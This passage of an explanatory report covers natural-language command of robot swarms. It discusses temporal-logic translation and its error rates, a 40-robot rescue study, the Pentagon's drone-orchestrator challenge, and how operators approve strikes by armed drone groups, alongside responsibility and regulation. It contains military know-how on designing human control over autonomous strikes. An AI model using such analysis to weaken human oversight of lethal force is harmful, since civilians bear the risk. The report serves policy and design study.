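- **n:** the robots have finished searching the north building.
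- **b:** all the robots are at the base.
- **c:** at least one robot is in the courtyard.

The order then becomes

◇(n ∧ ◇b) ∧ □¬c

The symbols have these meanings:

- **◇** means "eventually", that is, now or at some later moment.
- **□** means "always".
- **¬** means "not", so □¬c means that no robot is ever in the courtyard.
- **∧** means "and".

The first half requires the search to be finished at some moment and all the robots to be at the base at that moment or later. The second ◇ is inside the brackets because the return has to come after the search. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern for a robot that has to visit a street and then a house.

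The formula is the same length for 5 robots or 50 because its statements describe the whole group. The planner decides which robot searches which floor.

The checker can test a plan by converting the formula into an automaton, a diagram of the stages a mission can be in. This order needs four stages: searching, returning, finished and broken. The mission moves from searching to returning when the search is complete, and to finished when all the robots are back. If any robot enters the courtyard at any stage, the mission moves to broken and stays there. A plan passes if it ends in the finished stage.

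Software can follow the same diagram during the mission. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to detect when the robots can no longer complete their orders. In the example, the warning would come only after a robot had entered the courtyard.

### What the checker catches and what it misses

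The checker compares the plan with the formula and has no access to what the operator meant. Here are two ways a model could misread the order:

- **◇n ∧ ◇b ∧ □¬c** leaves out the brackets, so the robots may be at the base before the search instead of after it. They start at the base, so this formula never requires them to come back.
- **◇(n ∧ ◇b) ∧ (¬c U n)** uses the symbol U, for "until". It keeps the robots out of the courtyard only until they have finished the search.

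The table shows which plans the checker would accept under each formula:

| Planned route | Correct formula | Return misread | Courtyard rule misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the courtyard both ways | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Through the courtyard both ways | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Around the courtyard, then stay in the building | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Around the courtyard on the way out, through it on the way back | Reject | Reject | Accept |

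The checker catches every plan that breaks the order when it uses the correct formula, but with either of the other two it approves a plan the operator had ruled out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check what AI agents do, warns that passing a check gives false assurance when the formula is wrong.

The formula can also be right while the statements in it are wrong. The model may have picked the wrong building, or the operator may have meant "never cross" to include flying over the courtyard, while the software applies it only to robots on the ground. Drones at Fort Campbell could also be up to 5 metres from their measured positions, so a route planned 2 metres from the courtyard might pass the check and still take a drone into it.

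An operator is more likely to notice these mistakes on a map than in a formula. If the model has misread the instruction to return, the planned route may end at the north building. If it has misread the courtyard rule, the route home may cross the courtyard. Such mistakes are easy to see with one robot but harder with 40. The software could also translate the formula back into English, but a language model might repeat the operator's words instead of describing what the formula requires.

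### How often language models misread orders

Schön and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. They ran three tests:

- **Errands:** 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, moves objects and takes photos.
- **Unfamiliar patterns:** 1,992 sentences about colours, many with one condition inside another. None had the same structure as the examples used to train the smaller models.
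- **Mine rover:** 599 commands for a vehicle that inspects a mine and helps with blasting.

The table gives the share of instructions that each system translated wrongly:

| System | Errands | Unfamiliar patterns | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5% | 26.7% | 3.8% |
| Schön and colleagues' small translator | 20.0% | 33.7% | 4.6% |
| Best small language model trained for the task | 19.9% | 47.8% | 16.4% |

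Even the lowest of these error rates adds up over a mission. If errors are independent and the rate is 2.8%, the chance that the model misreads at least one of 25 orders is about 51% (1 − 0.972²⁵). At a rate of 9%, it is about 91%.

The large models run in data centres, so an operator would lose the translator if the link failed. Schön and colleagues designed a translator to run on the robot. It answers multiple-choice questions about the order, such as whether there is a place the robot must avoid, and assembles the formula from the answers. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, it took about a second per instruction in two of the tests and about seven seconds in the test of unfamiliar patterns.

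This method always produces a valid formula, but the formula can still have the wrong meaning. For errands and the mine rover, the translator can also produce only the kinds of order its designers anticipated, like a playbook. Schön and colleagues avoided this restriction for the unfamiliar patterns by using a second version, which builds the formula in layers, starting with the outermost symbol and filling in all the gaps in each layer at once.

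The rover test probably makes the task look easier than it would be in the field. Its commands combined up to three requirements from eleven families, and a language model had reworded them. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce. Their tests also used only orders for one robot, so they did not cover phrases such as "half of you" or "the nearest two".

For tasks without such a fixed list, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study with a rate of errors in meaning below 10%. Asking the operator to clarify an order or breaking it into smaller parts reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

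In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) found that for one requirement, several models often wrote an if-then rule in the wrong direction, a mistake that is easy to overlook. For example, the order "If you find a person, call for help" would become "If you call for help, you have found a person." A robot that found someone and did nothing would obey the reversed rule. Models did better when a requirement clearly stated what should trigger an action, what the action was and when it applied, so operators may be able to reduce errors by phrasing their orders that way.

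### Forty robots in a chemical plant

Chen and colleagues combined a language model with temporal logic to direct rescue robots in a simulated chemical plant. One operator supervised 40 flying, wheeled, tracked and legged robots as they dealt with fires, casualties, leaks and damaged equipment.

The logic determines the order of the tasks, such as rescuing people before fighting fires. The language model then works out how to do each task, using a library of earlier plans, and a scheduling program assigns the steps to robots. For one gas fire, the best plan was to use a metal mesh, with water and soil as alternatives. A drone searched for a mesh for two minutes and found none, so the system switched to water.

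In an 11-minute run, the system divided 41 tasks into 155 steps and carried them out in an acceptable order. In a harder comparison with seven other methods, it completed 96% of its tasks, while the next best completed 76%.

According to the paper's supplement, human experts wrote the formula from emergency plans in English, so these results do not show that a language model can translate an operator's rules into logic. Even experts can make mistakes with this notation. Read literally, one part of the printed formula requires a rescue to be under way whenever nobody is trapped or poisoned. The error may be in the paper and not in the software, but a checker would enforce an error like this without flagging it.

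The operator was also busy, making 140 inputs during the 11-minute run, or about one every five seconds. Most of these inputs identified or confirmed what the robots had seen, or helped the language model to plan. When Chen and colleagues removed the human check, plan quality, scored by comparison with experts' plans, fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4.

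Eighteen volunteers, three of them experts, tried three scenarios with the system and with manual planning. They wore sensors and filled in questionnaires on workload and usability.

| Measure | Manual planning | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Time for non-experts to make a plan | 101 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Plan quality | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Average workload rating | 2.6 | 2.3 |

With the system, experts made better plans than non-experts, scoring 9.8 against 9.0. They also intervened more often, averaging 1.1 times against 0.3. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the non-experts' unfamiliarity with emergency work. A person who doesn't know how to fight a gas fire may accept a poor plan because they can't see what is wrong with it. The comparison is weak, though, because there were only three experts. Practice helped the whole group, whose success rate rose from 59% to 88% during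 training.

The paper is unclear about how much workload fell. The ratings in its table imply a drop of 11.5%, but it also reports a 49% drop from the same kind of questionnaire, and its abstract describes the 49% as a fall in physiological stress. The study compared plain language with planning by hand, so it does not show whether plain language is easier than calling plays from a menu.

Chen and colleagues also ran the system on two drones, four wheeled robots and two legged robots in a 16 by 14 metre model plant. The robots completed all eight tasks in ten minutes. Three operators supervised fewer than three robots each on average, and each operator intervened about 16 times. The system assumed a continuous radio link, which robots in a real disaster might not have.

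### SwarmChat

*SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) lets the operator choose between interpretations of an order before any robot moves. The operator types keywords such as "move", "forward" and "patrol", and the software offers four possible commands, such as "patrol the area" or "move forward and patrol". The operator picks one, chooses whether to send it by text, voice or direct control, and selects one of three small wheeled robots to receive it.

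Letting the operator choose among several possible meanings is a sensible safeguard, because it shows how the software has interpreted the words. But each command goes to a single robot, so the effort still grows with the number of robots. The software also uses fixed rules to identify the operator's intention. For example, the word "patrol" turns on patrol mode.

Eumi and colleagues reported scores for four sample commands but did not measure an error rate or run a user study. The scores depend largely on how many words a suggestion shares with the operator's keywords, and a suggestion that shares none still starts at 0.6 out of 1. For the command "run right", the part of the system that identifies intentions turned on patrol mode, which appears to be a mistake. Four commands are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

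### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets a person command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. In its launch notice, DIU (2026) asked for an "orchestrator" that works with many makes of vehicle and turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for them. Companies would face increasingly difficult tests, and those that failed one would be eliminated.

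In the notice, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Autonomous Warfare Group, asked for orders that express effects, constraints, timing and priorities in ordinary words, without menus or programming. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) reported that the detailed guidance required prototypes to carry out common military commands, such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" (a slanting formation). Another example told vehicles to hold their position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

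The second example leaves open whether the vehicles should attack, retreat or only report when the threat crosses the line. It is also easy to mistranslate. The symbol U, for "until", requires the second event to happen at some point, so "hold position U threat crosses" can be satisfied only if the threat eventually crosses. A planner that can't guarantee this might reject a reasonable order. The correct symbol is W, for "weak until", which lets the vehicles wait indefinitely.

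According to Breaking Defense, the guidance also required the software to work over unreliable radio links and to show operators which vehicles they could reach, so that they would not make "false assumptions of control". An operator who gives a new order to ten drones needs to know if only six have received it.

Some participants wanted language models to have a narrow role. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected, but its technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm or choose targets. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation. Even with this limit, a mistranslated order could send the drones to the wrong place, which raises the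 question of who would be responsible.

Google's proposal for the Pentagon's drone swarm contest was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

The day after the launch, the Pentagon released a video of a separate experiment in which a lead drone and three attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The defence company Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that one operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The experiment did not test whether software could understand a spoken order.

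On 19 November 2026, the department announced that the programme had advanced. It said it had evaluated how well operators could assign tasks to different vehicles, manage them and understand what they were doing, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The update did not mention plain language and gave no figures for vehicles per operator or misread orders. The department plans to publish the results when the challenge ends.

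## Approval and responsibility when one order moves many robots

Suppose that at 14:00 an operator orders 12 armed drones to destroy any rocket launchers they find in a valley during the next hour. The operator has chosen the valley, the hour and the type of target, but software will choose which drone attacks, where and when. A truck carrying pipes enters the valley after the order is given, and at 14:40 drone 7 destroys it. The operator approved the task that led to the strike, but nobody decided to attack that truck.

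Even a single drone can act long after its operator gives an order. A group's actions are harder to foresee because the planner keeps reassigning work. For example, drone 3 may be assigned to search one end of a valley until its battery runs low and drone 7, which has an older camera, takes over. An operator who carefully reviewed the plan beforehand could not have foreseen that drone 7 would be the one to encounter a truck there.

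### Approving every act

The operator could require every drone to ask before it attacks, but the effort is then O(n) again.

If each decision takes 20 seconds, one person can make 30 in ten minutes. Suppose a large group of drones sends 50 requests in that time, one every 12 seconds. The operator can respond in three ways:

- Hurry, and spend 12 seconds on each request instead of 20.
- Take the full 20 seconds and let a queue build up. The last request then gets an answer almost seven minutes after it arrives, when a truck travelling at 30 km/h could be more than 3 km away.
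- Examine 30 requests and approve the other 20 without looking at them.

Adding people helps, but it undoes much of the staff reduction that team command was meant to bring. If 100 drones each send one request every ten minutes, and each answer takes 20 seconds, there are 2,000 seconds of work in every ten minutes. That requires at least four people, or five if each is to be busy no more than 70% of the time.

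Some systems act unless the operator objects, as one version of Cummings and Mitchell's software did after 30 seconds. A veto gives the operator no extra time to think, and it lets the drones carry out all 20 attack requests that nobody examines. Requiring approval would prevent those attacks.

Approving each act also gives a person less control than it seems to. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that she questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. Rovira and colleagues' experiment supports that doubt, since wrong recommendations did more damage when the software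 was usually right. An operator who has just approved 40 sound requests has little reason to check the next one closely.

### What the alternatives save and what they cost

An operator can keep some control over individual robots without approving everything they do. The table compares several arrangements for an invented mission with 50 actions, five of which are mistakes. Each decision takes 20 seconds, including approval of the original order. In the fourth row, software flags four of the mistakes and five correct actions. In the last row, five of the 50 actions are serious enough to need separate approval.

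| Arrangement | Decisions | Operator's time | Acts that nobody examines beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the order and every act | 51 | 17 minutes | 0 |
| Approval of the order only | 1 | 20 seconds | 50 |
| Three phases, each started by a signal | 3 | 1 minute | 50 |
| Approval of the order, then alerts for exceptions | 10 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 41 |
| Approval of the order, then of grave acts only | 6 | 2 minutes | 45 |

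Limits on area, time and target type take little effort because the operator sets them once, as part of the order. They reduce what can go wrong between approval and action. If six civilian trucks an hour pass through the valley, a one-hour order puts about six at risk, while a ten-minute order puts about one at risk. But the ten-minute order misses a launcher that arrives in the eleventh minute, unless the operator keeps renewing the order.

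Limits for a group need more careful wording than limits for one robot. For a group of 12 drones, "attack at most one target" could allow one attack in total, or 12 if each drone applies the limit separately. The drones can keep a shared count only while they have a radio link. A designer could instead give the permission to one drone in advance, but the group would lose that permission if the drone crashed.

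A limit on target type depends on the software recognising the target, and in the valley the software mistook pipes for a launcher. An object's use can also change. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that a civilian bus that carried soldiers may be carrying only civilians by the time of the strike. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

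Phases that wait for a signal, like those in the Fort Campbell mission plans, let the operator decide with newer information. In the valley, the drones could search first and attack only after a second signal. The number of signals depends on the number of phases, not the number of drones. But a drone that can fly for 20 minutes loses a quarter of that time if it waits five minutes for a signal, and if the radio link fails, the attack can't begin. The second signal achieves little if the display shows only "six launchers found", because the operator still can't see that one of them is a truck full of pipes.

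Alerts save the operator from examining routine acts, but the software then determines which acts the operator sees. If it confidently mistakes pipes for a launcher, nothing triggers an alert. Frequent alerts can also take up the time they were supposed to save. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, cites a study in which drones failed to measure people's heart rates in a third of the recordings. At that rate, a search that found 60 casualties would produce about 20 alerts for unusable readings alone.

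The operator could also inspect a single drone and recall it. This adds no work until the operator does it, but the operator has to know which drone to choose, and a display that summarises the group may not show that. Inspecting a drone also requires a radio link that can carry pictures, and the operators at Fort Campbell had no live video.

Recalling drone 7 may not stop the attack, either. If the truck is still on the planner's target list, the planner may send drone 8 instead. An interface therefore needs one command to withdraw a drone and another to remove a target for the whole group.

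Separate approval for grave acts works well when such acts are rare. A rescue drone might choose its own route and take photographs, but need approval before making a decision that could leave someone without help. Longo describes a system for sorting casualties from the air that has a "violet" category for cases where declaring a person dead remotely would be unethical. Longo also cites experiments suggesting that people stay more engaged and follow ethical rules better when software advises them or handles particular tasks than when it sorts the casualties by itself.

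In an attack, however, almost every request is grave. If all 50 acts in the table are strikes, the operator has to make 50 separate decisions again.

Logs can help investigators find out why drone 7 attacked the truck. A record of the operator's commands would show only one order, given at 14:00. Investigators would also need to know when the planner replaced drone 3, what drone 7's camera recorded and what the operator's screen showed at 14:40. Longo recommends recording the reasons people had at the time as well as the outcome, but warns that employers could use data collected to detect fatigue, such as heart rate, to rank or discipline staff.

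A designer can easily combine these methods when there are few targets. The drones could search the valley, send a picture of each proposed target and wait. If they found six, the operator could examine every one in two minutes, and a ten-minute limit on the attack would leave less time for other vehicles to arrive.

### Whether control over the task is enough

Supporters of group approval can point out that a commander who orders 30 soldiers to take a hill sets the objective and the limits but does not approve each shot. Longo cites research showing that even without autonomous weapons, armed forces divide the work of choosing and attacking targets among many people, none of whom has full control.

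Turkey took a similar position at UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Turkey's delegate said that references to control and human judgement should not mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In Turkey's view, a weapon could perform functions by itself within mission limits that a person had already authorised.

The comparison with a commander leaves out the soldiers' own judgement. If an enemy drops his rifle, each of the 30 can notice, hold fire and answer for that decision later. A drone can't be held responsible for what it does, and it may not recognise a surrender unless its designers prepared it to.

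Artillery is a closer comparison in this respect, because one order can fire many shells and nobody judges each one separately. But shells land soon after the order, near a place that people chose, while the drones in the valley choose among vehicles for an hour. The argument for group approval is therefore strongest when the targets are fixed, the area is small and the attack is short.

Others hold that a person must judge each use of force. The facts that make an attack lawful can change in seconds, for example when a fighter surrenders or a child runs into the street, so an operator can't judge them in advance for a whole group. On this view, if one person can make only 30 careful decisions in ten minutes, that person's robots should carry out no more than 30 strikes in that time.

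The rule is hardest to follow in defence. If 50 drones attack a ship within two minutes, one person has time for only six decisions. Judging acts separately can also hide their combined effect. An operator who receives a separate request to destroy each of a town's three bridges might approve each one because the other two are still standing, and so cut the town off. Someone who judged the order as a whole would be more likely to notice that it would isolate the town.

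The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. Under that rule, the operator could not send the drones to attack soldiers in the valley, even with careful limits on time and area.

Much of this debate concerns "meaningful human control", or control that goes beyond formal approval. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told an earlier session of the UN talks that people can be meaningfully responsible for weapons only if they have such control over them.

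Longo argues that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does, and that putting a person "in the loop" does not guarantee such control. People need control over the mission's purpose and limits, over morally significant classifications, and over when the software must refer a decision to a person. Within those limits, drones may navigate, map and search by themselves, without a person directing each one.

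Longo applies two conditions from earlier philosophical work:

- **Tracking:** The system must respond to the facts and reasons that justify the mission. Drones that mistake pipes for launchers don't meet this condition, and neither do drones that keep attacking after the operator tells them about a ceasefire.
- **Tracing:** At least one responsible person or institution must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. If nobody could have known that drone 7's camera confuses pipes with launchers, the mission fails this condition even though an operator approved it.

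Operators need to be able to contest a decision by challenging unreliable data or an unexpected change in the level of automation. Longo would extend this right to public bodies and the people a swarm affects, who might object to the swarm's purpose, its effect on their privacy or the way it excludes some people.

These conditions require more than an approval button, but they don't determine how many robots one person can control. Longo reviewed existing research instead of running an experiment, and describes the resulting design advice as working hypotheses. People in Hunt and colleagues' experiment often failed to identify one missing drone, so one person may be able to control only a few robots when control depends on noticing a single one.

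Longo also asks for the ability to intervene only "where feasible". That may be acceptable for a search, because the operator can send the drones back to an area they missed. But a strike can't be undone, so the right to contest it afterwards doesn't help the people in the truck.

### Who answers for a mistake

After the strike on the truck, everyone involved can blame someone else. The operator followed procedure, the commander relied on expert advice, and the engineers built a system that passed its tests. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which harm has occurred but no single person seems to deserve the blame.

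Longo warns that in practice the blame tends to fall on the operator, who is nearest to the system. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Requiring a person to approve every act can make this worse, because it encourages them to approve requests without checking and shifts responsibility away from designers and institutions.

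Longo cites four conditions for effective oversight. The supervisor must have the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. The operator in the valley had only a summary of 12 drones and no picture of the truck, and so lacked access to the relevant information. If the radio link was down at 14:40, the operator also lacked the power to change the outcome.

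Longo instead proposes matching each person's responsibility to what that person can know and do. The first two columns of the table summarise an example from the report, and the third applies it to the valley.

| Role | Main responsibility | Question after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Interface engineers | Show clearly how uncertain the information is | Did the display show any doubt about the truck? |
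| Operator | Monitor the swarm and decide when to intervene | Could the operator see the truck in time to stop drone 7? |
| Mission commander | Set the objective and the acceptable risk, and authorise the mission | Was an hour too long for a valley with civilian traffic? |
| Organisation | Provide procedures, training and a clear division of roles | Did the operator's training cover the weaknesses of the older cameras? |

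Investigators also need to distinguish between kinds of failure. Longo separates overload or lack of skill from culpable rule-breaking and from reasonable disagreement about the rules. An operator who misses one bad request among 50 in ten minutes is probably overloaded, and punishing that operator would not reduce the workload for the next one.

### The rules in December 2026

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The current version dates from January 2023, and Oliverio still cited it as the department's policy in September 2026. The directive requires that the people in charge of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

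The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. If an operator sends 12 drones against six particular launchers parked by a bridge, the drones would seem to count as semi-autonomous, even though software decides which drone attacks which launcher. The same drones would count as autonomous if the operator sent them to attack any launcher in the valley.

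Under the directive, designers must also ensure that a weapon completes its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek further instructions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan argued that the definitions need an update because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

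The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report that sets out elements of a possible agreement.

According to the UN transcript, the group's chair explained before the adoption that a "specific group of targets" in the report means one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it chooses targets within that category, the system still counts as an autonomous weapon. Like the US definitions, this distinction depends on who chose the targets, not on how many weapons one order sends.

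The July draft of the report required human judgement and control, and listed measures for putting them into practice, according to the ICRC. It also prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. That condition could matter for swarms, because the same settings can produce different group behaviour.

Countries changed the draft before adopting it. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The chair told the same meeting that the adopted report still requires control and human judgement, and specifies how people exercise them. These statements appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Russia wanted each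 country to decide what form human control should take, while Austria insisted that people must always remain in control.

The report is not a treaty, and Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless described it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

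Those negotiations did not begin. On 21 November the convention's review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account from the advocacy group Lex International, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were gone from the text by 3:30 that morning. The existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons.

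Rescue teams in the European Union are subject to the AI Act. Longo notes that the act classifies AI systems for emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage as high-risk and requires human oversight of them.

US civil aviation rules count aircraft, not orders, so a pilot who sends one order to ten small drones still needs a waiver.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is preparing a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Badgi (2026) wrote in *Beyond Line of Sight* that the rule could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under government review on 3 December.

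Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. Ryan also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. These gaps matter more for a team than for a single drone, because one person can't steer ten drones away from a helicopter at once and the drones would have to avoid it themselves.
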